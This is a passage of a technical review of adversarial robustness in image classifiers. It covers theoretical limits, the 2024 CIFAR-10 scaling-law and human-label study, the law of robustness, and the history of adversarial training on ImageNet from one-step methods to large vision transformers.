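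$$h(\alpha, \varepsilon) = \min_{\mathcal{E}\,:\,\mu(\mathcal{E}) \ge \alpha} \mu(\mathcal{E}_\varepsilon)$$

where μ(ℰ) is the share of images in a region ℰ, and ℰ_ε is the region enlarged by ε in every direction. The minimum covers all regions that contain at least a share α of the images.

If images were vectors of 3,072 independent standard normal numbers, their typical length would be about 55. Of all error regions containing 1% of images, the one that grows most slowly when expanded is everything beyond a flat boundary 2.33 from the centre. Expanding it by 4.65, about 8% of an image's typical length, makes it cover 99% of images. A classifier that is 99% accurate on this distribution would therefore be vulnerable to fairly small ℓ2 changes on almost every image.

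*Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) is one of several papers with such results. Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) point out in *Empirically Measuring Concentration* that all these results rest on assumptions about the data that real images may not satisfy. The bound also no longer applies if a classifier makes no errors on clean images, because it then has no error region to enlarge.

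Mahloujifar and colleagues therefore estimated h from actual datasets, including MNIST and CIFAR-10. For ℓ∞ attacks, they considered error regions made up of everything outside a set of boxes and searched for the one that grew least. In most settings, the resulting limit was far below the error of the best robust networks. An earlier estimate by Gilmer and colleagues supports this for MNIST. They found a region containing 1% of the digits at an average ℓ2 distance of 6.59 from the others, whereas changes of length 1.5 fool an ordinary network on most digits. So concentration does not explain most of the observed vulnerability. Mahloujifar and colleagues add that even if a suitable error region exists, there may be no learning algorithm that can find a classifier with that region.

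*Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) uses similar geometry to prove that convolutional networks with random weights have adversarial examples, so the vulnerability can come from the network itself. Training changes those weights a great deal, so the proof does not apply to trained classifiers.

*Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) takes a more direct approach that works even when clean error is zero. It counts pairs of images, one from each of two classes, that an attacker can make identical. If no image appears in two pairs, every classifier makes at least one error per pair under attack. With 2,000 images per class and 500 such pairs, the error under attack is at least 500 out of 4,000, or 12.5%. Optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution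 onto another as efficiently as possible, finds the largest possible number of pairs. Bhagoji and colleagues prove that some classifier reaches the resulting minimum error, so the bound is exact for the images it covers.

They computed the bound for two classes at a time (cats and horses for CIFAR-10), using 2,000 training images from each. Under ℓ2 attacks, adversarially trained networks had a higher error than the bound, and the difference grew with the size of the attack. On CIFAR-10, training failed completely beyond an ℓ2 radius of 1.5. Under ℓ∞ attacks, they found the classes so well separated that the bounds were of little interest.

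Measurements by Yang and colleagues show that no two CIFAR-10 training images from different classes are within 0.063 of each other. At ε = 8/255 there are therefore no pairs to count, and the bound is zero. It stays at zero until ε reaches 0.106, or about 27 grey levels. The best network on the RobustBench leaderboard gets 26% of test images wrong at 8/255, and the bound accounts for none of this error.

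Like the separation result, a bound of zero applies only to the images in the sample, so it does not mean that zero error is possible on new images. It also does not account for images that an attack makes unrecognisable even to people.

### Robust classifiers that are hard to find

A robust classifier might also exist but take far too much computation to learn. *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, 2018) constructs a two-class task that has a robust classifier, but on which no efficient algorithm in the statistical query model can get robust accuracy meaningfully better than guessing. Algorithms in this model use only approximate averages over the data, never individual examples. Training by gradient descent broadly fits the model, since each step uses an average gradient.

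Bubeck, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators*, strengthened the result in two ways. For their task, there is a classifier that tolerates changes about as large as the examples themselves, and learning it is hard for every efficient algorithm if a standard cryptographic assumption holds. A pseudo-random generator turns a short random input into a long string that no efficient algorithm can tell from a truly random one. Anyone who knows a pattern hidden in this way can use it, but an efficient learner cannot discover it from examples.

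These results show that enough training data will not always produce a robust classifier, even if one exists. Training could therefore fail permanently despite the existence proof by Yang and colleagues. But both tasks are artificial, and nothing suggests that the classes of photographs are hidden as if by a cipher. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has also risen since 2017, which makes a hard computational barrier near the 2017 level very unlikely, though there could still be one at a higher level.

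### The measured cost in clean accuracy

The size of the trade-off in practice is easier to establish. Bunzel compared the clean accuracy of the robust networks on RobustBench with that of ordinarily trained networks of the same or a similar architecture.

| Test | Robust networks compared | Mean difference in clean accuracy (points) | Exact matches only (number of networks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 96 | −7.59 | −7.92 (41) |
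| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 20 | −3.50 | −4.04 (9) |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 38 | −17.47 | −13.96 (10) |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 30 | −8.52 | −8.52 (30) |

The ImageNet figure is the more reliable of the two main results, since all 30 networks have an exact match. On CIFAR-10, 55 of the 96 comparisons use a related architecture because nobody had published an ordinary accuracy for the exact one. Bunzel compares the WideResNet-70-16, for example, with a much smaller network that has 40 layers and eight times the standard width. The exact matches give almost the same average, so the approximations probably don't distort it much. (The captions under Bunzel's charts contradict these tables. One caption claims that no robust CIFAR-10 network exceeds 64% clean accuracy, but the ten most robust average 93.65%.)

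Bunzel took the ordinary accuracies from published papers and model collections, so the difference reflects other variations in training methods as well as adversarial training. About a quarter of the robust CIFAR-10 networks also used extra training data, which tends to raise clean accuracy and could hide part of the loss from adversarial training.

The average also combines old and new networks, and the newer ones lose less clean accuracy. The wide ResNet of 2017 lost 7.9 points when Mądry and colleagues trained it adversarially. The WideResNet-70-16 that Wang and colleagues trained on generated images in 2023 has 93.25% clean accuracy, about two points below the 95.34% of the standard network that Bunzel approximately matched to it. Over the same period, accuracy under AutoAttack rose by more than 26 points. Much of the early loss therefore came from the training methods and data of the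 time.

A trade-off like the one in the example by Tsipras and colleagues could still apply at higher accuracies. If the first feature were right 95% of the time, their theorem would limit a classifier with 95.76% clean accuracy to 80.6% accuracy under attack. The vision transformer of Wu and colleagues has that clean accuracy and a reported 74.97% under AutoAttack, so even the best results so far would fall below this limit. The 95% is only an illustration, and nobody has measured the corresponding value for photographs.

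## The 2024 study of model size, compute and human labels

If robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has a limit below 100%, it should level off as networks and training sets grow. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, estimated where this would happen. Their best network set the RobustBench record of 73.71%. They concluded that accuracy will stop rising near 90% however much computing power is used, and that people would do no better, because some attacked images no longer match their labels.

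### The training runs

The researchers trained eight wide ResNets, with 6 to 316 million parameters, on sets of 5 to 100 million images produced by seven generator settings of different quality. They measured quality by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of an image-recognition network's representations of generated and real images. A lower FID is better, and zero means no measurable difference. The seven settings had FIDs from 1.65 to 35.54.

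Each network saw nearly every image only once, so a larger training set always meant new images. Training used TRADES with ten attack steps per image, which takes about nine times as much computation as ordinary training. The analysis covered more than 230 combinations of network and training set. The test was 40 steps of PGD on real CIFAR-10 test images. This test takes far less computation than AutoAttack and gives accuracies about one point higher.

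### The loss formula

Bartoldson and colleagues fitted three different formulas to the results. The prediction of 90% comes from the second, which is equivalent to

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B\,(1+F)^{\zeta}}{D^{\beta}} + E\,(1+F)^{\gamma}$$

L is the test-set TRADES loss, which combines clean and robust performance. N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and F is their FID. The fit gave A = 6.69, B = 9.89, E = 0.48, α = 0.24, β = 0.23, γ = 0.16 and ζ = −0.28.

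The first term is the loss from having too small a network, and doubling N removes only about 15% of it. The second term is the loss from having too few images. Because ζ is negative, this term is smaller for poor images, so adding more of them helps less. The last term is the loss that remains with an infinitely large network and infinitely many images. It grows as the images get worse, and with perfect images it equals E.

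A straight line fitted to the same runs converts loss to accuracy under PGD:

$$\text{accuracy} = 1.2575 - 0.7496\,L$$

The formula gives an estimate of what causes the record network's errors when that network's values are entered: 366 million parameters, 500 million training samples and an FID of about 1.65.

| Source of loss | Loss | Cost in robust accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Network too small | 0.06 | 4.4 |
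| Too few images | 0.08 | 5.6 |
| Imperfect images | 0.08 | 6.1 |
| Irreducible loss E | 0.48 | 10.2 |

The formula predicts 73.6% for this network. It scored 73.71% under AutoAttack, so it would probably score slightly below 75% under PGD. That is a good prediction for a training set five times larger than any used in the fit.

On this account, lack of capacity is the smallest of the four problems, since an infinitely large network would gain only 4.4 points. Training that network on infinitely many images from the best current generator would bring it to about 84%, and reaching 90% would require perfect images.

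### Smaller networks trained on more images

The formula also shows how best to divide a fixed amount of computation between network size N and number of images D. Training takes about 7,822 × N × D arithmetic operations in total, and with good images the loss is lowest when N and D grow at almost the same rate. With ten times the computation, the network should be about three times larger and trained on about three times as many images. With the worst images, according to the first of the three formulas, much more of any increase should go into the network because extra bad images help so little.

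By this standard, the earlier record holder from Wang and colleagues was too large for its training set. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of compute to train a network with 79 million parameters instead of 267 million on more images. It reached 71.59% under AutoAttack, compared with 70.69% for the earlier network. The 73.71% result took more compute. It came from a WideResNet-94-16 trained on 500 million samples drawn from 300 million different generated images, plus one real CIFAR-10 photograph for every seven generated ones. Another network, trained only on generated images, reached 71.7%.

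These results are the strongest part of the study, because networks chosen using the formula beat the record. But those networks are close to the runs used to fit the formula, so their success is limited evidence for the plateau, which is further from those runs.

### How far to trust the plateau

Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time. By their formula, the best use of this compute is a network of about three trillion parameters trained on about 45 trillion perfect images. The record run took about 1.4 × 10²¹ operations, so the estimate extrapolates by a factor of about 700 million. The runs in the fit span only about three orders of magnitude.

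Their three formulas give different predictions long before that point. For existing images with an FID of 1.76, the predicted losses at 10²⁵ operations are 0.50, 0.61 and 0.63, which the straight line converts to accuracies of 88%, 80% and 79%. The first loss is below the minimum that the other two formulas allow for the same images (0.56 and 0.55). The first formula is a plain power law with no irreducible term, so it has no plateau. A loss that falls to zero isn't realistic either, but the height of the plateau depends heavily on the chosen formula. The third formula puts the plateau at 87% accuracy with perfect images.

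Converting loss to accuracy adds more uncertainty. The straight line fits the observed runs very well, but it would give an accuracy of 126% at zero loss, so the true relationship must bend somewhere. The fit of the loss formula also leaves out networks under 100 million parameters trained on more than 10 million good images, because their losses were higher than the formula allowed. Including them changes E only from 0.48 to 0.49.

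An earlier scaling law shows how such extrapolations can fail. Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, trained 320 CIFAR-10 networks, varying the size, the loss function, the number of attack steps and whether a million generated images were added. They took the best AutoAttack accuracy at each level of computation and fitted

$$\text{accuracy} = 50.86 \times C^{0.01}$$

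where C is the computation used. Ten times the computation multiplies accuracy by only 1.023, so their best result of 60.14% would rise to about 61.5%, and a hundredfold increase would give about 63%. The 2024 record network reached 73.71% with something like 30 to 40 times the computation of their largest runs. Their law described networks trained with at most a million generated images, and it stopped applying when other researchers used hundreds of millions of better ones.

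Debenedetti and colleagues had seen a hint of this, since accuracy rose faster with computation and network size mattered more in the runs that used generated images. They tried to repeat a result by Gowal and colleagues with the same set-up but got 59.92% instead of 63.58%. This unexplained difference is more than twice the predicted gain from ten times the computation. They also ran each configuration only once.

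The 2024 formula does better because it includes image quality, but it has no term for a new training method or a new type of network. All its networks are wide ResNets, tested only on CIFAR-10. Wu and colleagues report 74.97% for a vision transformer, which suggests that a different architecture has not made much difference so far.

*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compared 36 vision models under attacks that do not use a model's gradients. Ten times more training data reduced the attacks' success rate by about 3.2%, and a model ten times larger reduced it by about 13.4%. Most of these models had no adversarial training, so the result is weak evidence about the plateau. Some of the 2024 researchers have since turned to studying computation used when a model is run. In *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) still call CIFAR-10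 robustness unsolved. They find that longer reasoning helps vision-language models resist attacks mainly if adversarial training has already made them fairly robust.

### The human test

A plateau below 100% would make sense if some attacked images had really changed class. Bartoldson and colleagues checked the 2,629 test images that their best network got wrong under AutoAttack. GPT-4 and three members of the research team each assigned every attacked image to one of the ten classes and marked their confidence as low or high. The three people then did the same for the original images.

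On average, the people labelled about 1,675 of the attacked images correctly, or 64%. Nobody showed them the other 7,371 images, which the network had classified correctly, and the calculation assumes that they would have got all of those right:

$$\frac{7371 + 1675}{10000} = 90.46\%$$

The same calculation gives GPT-4 85.31%.

They counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four raters labelled it correctly, or if one rater did so with high confidence. This left 727 invalid images. In 39% of these, the network and most of the raters made the same mistake, for example because the attack had given a horse the features of a dog. The other images showed nothing clear. Removing all 727 from the test leaves 9,273 images, and the network's score becomes 7,371 / 9,273, or 79.49%.

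| | All 10,000 images | Without the 727 invalid images |
|---|---|---|
| Record network | 73.71% | 79.49% |
| Average person (estimated) | 90.46% | 96.46% |

Removing the invalid images raises both scores by about six points, so the gap between the network and people stays at 17 points. Most of the network's errors (1,902 of 2,629) were on images whose class people could still recognise.

The test has several weaknesses, and they do not all bias the result in the same direction. The raters were few and belonged to the team whose theory they were testing. They also made mistakes unrelated to the attack. Their accuracy on the attacked images was 25% lower than on the originals, so they got between 11% and 15% of the originals wrong too. Such mistakes account for roughly a third of their 954 errors, so the attack itself lowered their accuracy by about six points, not nine and a half.

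Guessing could hide some invalid images. If raters can only narrow an image down to three classes, and all four guess among those, at least two of them will be right about 41% of the time, and the image will count as valid. The correction also removes invalid images only from the network's errors. If the attack also made some of the 7,371 images that the network got right invalid, a fair test would remove those too, which would lower the 79.49% slightly.

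Bartoldson and colleagues point out that the attack targeted the network, not the human raters. An attack designed to fool these raters could only lower their accuracy further, so 90.46% is an upper limit on their accuracy under a real worst-case attack. Its closeness to the predicted plateau therefore looks like a coincidence, since the plateau is extrapolated from the losses of wide ResNets, while the human figure depends on three people and on which network was attacked.

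Invalid images don't by themselves limit a classifier's score either. Suppose an attacked photograph of a horse looks like a dog to everybody. RobustBench still counts "horse" as the right answer, and a classifier could give it, as long as no real dog photograph can be turned into the same picture. Yang and colleagues found no pairs of CIFAR-10 images from different classes that could be turned into the same picture at this radius. The human test suggests, however, that a classifier can get much above 90% only by disagreeing with people about what some pictures show.

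Some evidence suggests that robust training produces this kind of disagreement. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) made changes intended to alter an image's true class and asked 40 people to label the results. When people judged that the class had changed, classifiers that were more resistant to ordinary adversarial examples agreed with them less often, keeping the original label when they should have changed it.

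### Agreement between robust networks and people

Attacks on ordinary networks rarely make a picture look like something else. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022) explains why attacks on robust networks do, using the same kind of example as Tsipras and colleagues. In this example, images have one strong feature, which people look at, and many weak features, which can change without people noticing. A robust classifier relies on the strong feature, so an attacker has to change it. The share of invalid images could therefore rise as networks become more robust.

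In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested whether robust ImageNet classifiers see images much as people do, with 60 recruited participants. They used an image generator to search for pictures on which two robust networks confidently disagreed, with one choosing "lion", for example, and the other "race car". For each of 1,008 such pictures, ten participants chose between the two labels.

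Each of the four networks matched people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time on pictures designed to make it disagree with another of the four. The average has to be about 50%, because a person who agrees with one network of a pair disagrees with the other. The result shows only that none of the four is clearly closer to people than the rest. A better test compared people with 17 other robust networks that were not used to make the pictures. These networks agreed with a participant 67.3% of the time on average, while two participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The pictures were chosen to be difficult for networks of this kind, so agreement on ordinary photographs should be higher.

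Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, offer an explanation for the errors that people do not share. They studied the set of all images that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence. They sampled this set by starting from random noise and following the gradient until the network reached that confidence, then estimated how many independent directions the samples spread in. The estimate was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, compared with about 10 for real photographs of one class.

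A set that fills nearly every direction comes close to almost any image, so an attacker can move an image into it with only a small change. Across 18 networks, including the 2024 record holder, those with higher robust accuracy tended to have sets with fewer dimensions, but even the most robust networks' sets had about 250. Most samples from the most robust networks still looked like noise, though a few were recognisable horses, dogs and deer.

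The correlation does not show that the extra dimensions cause the errors, since adversarial training may reduce both. The comparison with photographs is also somewhat unfair. People would recognise a cat in a drawing or a badly faded print, so they accept a much wider set of images than the cat photographs in CIFAR-10. Still, the result fits the human test better than a hard limit does, because it allows a network to improve its accuracy on the 1,902 valid images.

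### A law relating robustness to size

The idea that robust networks must be large also has a theoretical basis. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that fitting data smoothly takes far more parameters than merely fitting it. They measure smoothness by the Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which the function can magnify a change in its input, with changes measured in Euclidean length. Suppose a function with p parameters fits n noisy training examples of dimension d, and its average squared error is below the noise level σ² by an amount Δ. Then, with high probability and up to constants and logarithms,

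$$\mathrm{Lip}(f) \;\ge\; \frac{\Delta}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

A function with about n parameters can fit n training examples, but its Lipschitz constant is about √d, where d is the input dimension, so small changes to the input can change its output a lot. Keeping the constant small takes about nd parameters.

The theorem has three assumptions. First, small changes to the parameters must change the function only slightly, and the parameters must not be enormous. Second, the labels must contain some randomness, since otherwise a small network might represent the true rule exactly. Third, the inputs must satisfy isoperimetry, which means that any smooth function of them stays close to its average on nearly all inputs, as it does for high-dimensional Gaussian data. The inputs may also come from a mixture of such distributions.

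For exact fits to random labels of +1 and −1, the proof has a short outline:

1. Take one fixed function with Lipschitz constant L. By isoperimetry its output is nearly constant, so it can equal +1 or −1 often, but not both. The rarer value has a probability of at most about exp(−d/L²).
2. Both labels occur many times among the n examples, so the chance that this function fits them all is at most about exp(−nd/L²).
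3. A network with p parameters can represent roughly exp(p) functions that differ noticeably.
4. The chance that any of them fits is then at most exp(p − nd/L²), which is tiny unless L is at least about √(nd/p).

Bubeck and Sellke compared the law with the MNIST experiment on network size by Mądry and colleagues, a comparison they called "highly speculative". In that experiment, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at three million. If digits vary in only 15 to 150 dimensions, nd is between one and ten million, roughly in line with those parameter counts. But the experiment measured ℓ∞ robustness on test images, while the law is about ℓ2 smoothness and training error.

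On CIFAR-10 the law does not explain much. With 50,000 images of 3,072 values each, nd is about 154 million, and the WideResNet-70-16 has 266 million parameters. Even the smaller network of 2017 could fit its training images under attack. It failed on new images, which the law does not cover. The law's conclusion also does not apply with early stopping, because the network never fits the noise.

The proved constants are also too weak for a dataset of this size. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) restates the theorem with a factor of 1/512 in front of the bound and requires nΔ² to be at least 4,096 × ln(16/δ), where δ is the allowed probability of failure. For 50,000 examples and δ = 5%, Δ must be at least 0.69. Since Δ cannot exceed the noise level, at least 22% of two-class labels would have to be wrong at random. CIFAR-10's labels are much more accurate than that.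 *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops the isoperimetry assumption but does not supply the missing link to test images.

Bubeck and Sellke suggest that a robust ImageNet classifier would need 10 to 100 billion parameters, while the networks that researchers had trained robustly had 0.1 to 1 billion. Their estimate assumes 14 million images and an effective dimension in the thousands. They also cite a measured dimension of about 40, which would reduce the requirement to 560 million parameters. Using the usual ImageNet training set, which has only 1.28 million images, would reduce it further. Depending on the dimension and number of images used, existing robust ImageNet networks are either far too small or already large enough.

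## Adversarial training on ImageNet

Strong attacks fooled the first adversarially trained ImageNet networks on about 99% of images. Much of the early trouble came from using weak attacks in both training and testing. By 2024, one network classified 71.0% of images correctly under AutoAttack at 4/255. The later progress came from more computation, newer architectures and about a thousand times as many photographs.

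### One-step training in 2016

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, trained Inception v3, a convolutional network, on batches in which half of the images were attacked. Their attack resembles FGSM, but it moves the image towards the label that the network considers least likely, y_LL:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x - \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y_{LL})\big)$$

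They drew a new ε of up to 16/255 for each image, because networks trained at a single ε resisted only attacks of that size. Then they tested the network under the same one-step attack and under an iterative version that changes each pixel by one grey level per step.

| Radius ε | Trained network, one-step attack | Trained network, iterative attack | Ordinary network, iterative attack |
|---|---|---|---|
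| 2/255 | 73.5% | 29.1% | 23.3% |
| 4/255 | 74.0% | 7.5% | 5.5% |
| 8/255 | 74.5% | 3.0% | 1.8% |
| 16/255 | 73.9% | 1.5% | 0.7% |

Under the one-step attack, the adversarially trained network was almost as accurate as on clean images, where it scored 77.6%. Under the iterative attack at 4/255, which takes only five steps, it was just two percentage points more accurate than the ordinary network.

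Training on FGSM itself produced higher accuracy on attacked images than on clean ones. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its change to the image, and this single-step change is so predictable that the network can infer the label from it. Kurakin and colleagues called this label leaking. It probably also explains why the FGSM-trained network in Cevher's lecture course did better under FGSM than on unaltered photographs.

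"Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale" also reports that using iterative attacks in training brought no benefit, and suggests that much larger networks might be necessary. Later results with an ordinary ResNet-50 show that network size was not the main obstacle.

### Adversarial logit pairing

Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, moved to PGD, training for about six days on 53 graphics processors (GPUs). On a mixture of clean and attacked images, PGD training gave only 3.9% accuracy under attacks of up to ten steps and 16/255. They then added a penalty for any difference between the network's scores on a clean image x and on its attacked version x̃:

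$$J + \frac{\lambda}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big\lVert z(x_i) - z(\tilde{x}_i)\big\rVert^2$$

J is the usual adversarial training loss on a batch of m images, z(x) is the list of logits, and λ is the weight of the penalty. Accuracy under the same attacks rose to 27.9%, which they reported as the best result on ImageNet.

These figures are for targeted attacks, which try to produce one particular wrong label and are much easier to resist than untargeted attacks, which can produce any wrong label. If a network gives a photograph of a husky a score of 10 for "husky", 9 for "malamute" and −2 for "teapot", an untargeted attack only has to close a gap of 1, while an attack aimed at "teapot" has to close a gap of 12. The argument for using targeted attacks is that ImageNet contains many near-identical classes, such as similar breeds of dog, and confusing two of those is hardly a meaningful error.

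Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, ran the original test code on the released network. Raising the number of PGD steps from 20 to 100 was enough to lower accuracy significantly. With up to 1,000 steps, the results at 16/255 were:

| Test of adversarial logit pairing | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original claim, targeted, up to 10 steps | 27.9% |
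| Re-evaluation, targeted, up to 1,000 steps | 0.6% |
| Re-evaluation, untargeted, up to 1,000 steps | 0.1% |

The targeted attack produced the chosen label on 98.6% of images. In plots, the loss around test images was sometimes bumpier than for an ordinary network. This mild gradient masking meant that gradient attacks needed more steps, but they still succeeded.

Kannan and colleagues acknowledged the result but said their published figures came from different networks, which they had not released. The re-evaluation therefore does not strictly refute the 27.9%. A second re-evaluation, *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (2018), used many random restarts and searched over PGD's settings. It found that the logit-paired networks were not drastically more robust than networks trained with adversarial training alone.

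Engstrom and colleagues also point out that the method departs from robust optimisation. It minimises the loss on clean images as well, and its training attacks aim at a chosen label instead of maximising the loss on the correct one. Even a very low training loss would therefore be little evidence about the worst case. Their table lists 1.5% on ImageNet for the robust-optimisation defence, but the table by Kannan and colleagues lists that figure for the one-step network of 2016 and 3.9% for PGD training.

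### PGD training on 128 GPUs

PGD training could do much better than the 3.9% suggested. In *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018) trained only on attacked images, using 30 attack steps for each. Against a ten-step targeted PGD attack with perturbations of up to 16/255, their 101-layer ResNet kept 49.7% accuracy and their 152-layer ResNet kept 52.5%.

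The two experiments differ in network, attack steps and length of training, so no single change explains the gap. Part of it may come from batch normalisation, which rescales each feature using its average and spread over the batch. Kannan and colleagues mixed clean and attacked images, which can have different averages. *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale* (2019) reports that normalising "in the right manner" is essential on ImageNet, and that even networks usually considered deep are too shallow for adversarial training.

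The architectural idea of Xie and colleagues was to clean up the features inside the network. They noticed that a tiny change to the pixels grows into conspicuous noise in later layers, in regions with nothing relevant in them. Their best version adds four blocks, each of which computes a weighted average over all positions in the image:

$$y_i = \frac{1}{C(x)}\sum_{j} f(x_i, x_j)\,x_j$$

Here x_i is the feature at position i, f measures how closely two features match, and C(x) makes the weights add up to 1. The block passes the result through a small layer and adds it to the original features, so the network can keep detail that the averaging would remove.

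These blocks raised accuracy from 52.5% to 55.7%, which accounts for 3.2 of the 27.8 points by which the final network beat the accuracy claimed for logit pairing. The rest came from the baseline, which combined heavier PGD training with a larger network.

The network's accuracy fell to 42.6% under 2,000 attack steps, so a ten-step test overstated its accuracy under attack by at least 13 points. The network won a 2018 contest with 50.6% accuracy on a secret set of images against 48 unknown attackers. The attackers did not have access to the network, and an image counted as correct only if the network classified it correctly against all of them.

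### Reducing the cost

Each PGD step adds a forward and a backward pass, so training with 30 steps takes roughly 31 times as much computation as ordinary training. Xie and colleagues trained their 152-layer baseline for 52 hours on 128 GPUs, or nearly 6,700 GPU-hours.

Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training for Free!*, observed that the backward pass for updating the parameters can also give the gradient for the pixels at almost no extra cost. Their method works like this:

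1. Add the current perturbation to a batch of images and run one forward and one backward pass.
2. Use the result twice, to update the parameters θ and to move the perturbation by a full step of ε, clipped to the ball.
3. Repeat this m times on the same batch, then use the last perturbation as the starting point for the next batch.

Dividing the number of passes through the dataset by m keeps the total computation close to that of ordinary training. The attack is less accurate than PGD because the parameters θ change after every step.

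On CIFAR-10, "free" adversarial training, which replays each minibatch m times, matched seven-step PGD training with m = 8 (46.3% accuracy against 45.5% under PGD with ten restarts) and took about a seventh of the time. On ImageNet, with perturbations of up to 2/255, a ResNet-50 trained with m = 4 had 43.4% accuracy under 100 steps of untargeted PGD, compared with 0.04% for an ordinary ResNet-50.

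In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) returned to a single FGSM step but started it from a random point in the perturbation ball. They also borrowed techniques from speed contests for ordinary training: a cyclic learning rate that reduces the number of passes through the data, half-precision arithmetic for much of the computation, and smaller images early in training.

The table compares ResNet-50 networks trained and tested at 4/255 with untargeted PGD, each on a machine with four GPUs.

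| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step PGD | 64.1% | 36.3% | 174 hours |
| "Free", m = 4 | 60.2% | 31.8% | 50 hours |
| One step, random start | 55.5% | 30.2% | 12 hours |

The first two rows come from Shafahi and colleagues and the last from Wong and colleagues, who used different GPUs and added ten restarts to the attack. When Wong and colleagues tested a network trained with the "free" method, it scored 31.1%, so the two attacks are roughly equal in strength.

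Going from two-step PGD to one step with a random start cuts training time by more than 90%, but lowers accuracy by about six points under attack and nearly nine on clean images. On CIFAR-10, with the same speed tricks applied to both methods, seven-step PGD reached 50.7% accuracy under attack and Wong and colleagues' best one-step network reached 46.1%, although they describe their method as being as effective as PGD training. The tricks also account for much of the time saving, since PGD training with them reached 45% in 17 minutes, compared with six minutes for the one-step method.

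Using the saved time to train a deeper network recovers most of the lost accuracy. A 152-layer ResNet trained with the "free" method kept 36.0% accuracy against perturbations of 4/255 and took about 2.4 times as long to train as the ResNet-50. This supports the idea that capacity matters, though the gain was much smaller than later ones.

### Catastrophic overfitting

In one-step training, accuracy under PGD can suddenly fall to 0%, even on the training images. Wong and colleagues named this failure catastrophic overfitting. Robust overfitting, by contrast, is gradual and appears only on test images.

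Their CIFAR-10 results at 8/255 show that whether the collapse happens depends on small details of the attack. The third column gives the typical size of the change to a pixel value, assuming that the direction of the step does not depend on the starting point.

| Starting point | Step size | Typical change, as a share of ε | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 8/255 | 100% | 0.00% |
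| Random | 8/255 | 82% | 44.01% |
| Random | 10/255 | 89% | 46.06% |
| Random | 16/255 | 100% | 0.00% |

After a random start, a step of ε changes half of the pixel values by the full ε and the rest by amounts spread evenly between zero and ε. A step of 2ε moves every value to the edge of the ball, wherever it started.

Wong and colleagues thought that the training images had to cover the whole ball, not just its corners. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) disputes this. It reports that ten-step PGD training, altered to test the idea, still reached 50.6% accuracy, about the same as without the alteration. It attributes the benefit of a random start to a shorter average change, because FGSM's linear approximation of the network is better over shorter distances. The third column of the table fits that explanation.

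A random start may only postpone the problem. In the CIFAR-10 runs of *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022), it delayed the collapse from the 20th pass through the data to the 70th. A random start also fails at larger radii. Stopping training as soon as PGD accuracy on a few training images drops preserves some robustness (38.9% for the network in the first row). Other remedies start the attack from perturbations found earlier in training, or penalise the network when its gradient differs between the clean and the attacked image. *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (2024) says the mechanism has still not been adequately explained.

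Some evidence suggests that one-step training gives real robustness when it does not collapse. Wong and colleagues applied the exact solver of Tjeng and colleagues to small MNIST networks at ε = 0.1. The proved accuracy was 96.8% after one-step training and 96.7% after PGD training. The solver was too slow to use at ε = 0.3 or on anything larger than MNIST.

### Newer architectures

Most of this early work used ResNets. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023) compared vision transformers with ConvNeXts, convolutional networks that borrow design choices from transformers. Both normally begin by cutting the image into separate patches. Singh and colleagues replaced this first stage, or stem, with a short series of convolutions.

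The change is small, but together with a better training scheme it had a significant effect on robustness. ConvNeXts with the new stem were the most robust at every size compared under the ℓ∞ attacks used in training. Transformers with the new stem coped best with ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks, which training had not included. (The ℓ1 norm adds up the absolute changes to all pixel values.)

By early 2024, the record accuracy under AutoAttack, with perturbations of up to 4/255, was 59.6%, and the largest adversarially trained networks had about 200 million parameters. Nearly all of the improvement since the ResNet-50s came without extra training images. Of the 30 robust ImageNet networks that Bunzel took from RobustBench, 29 used no additional data.

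### A billion photographs with captions

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, raised the record by 11.4 points to 71.0%. They trained a vision transformer with a billion parameters on DataComp-1B, a collection of about 1.3 billion web images. (The Wang and colleagues who set a CIFAR-10 record in 2023 are a different group.)

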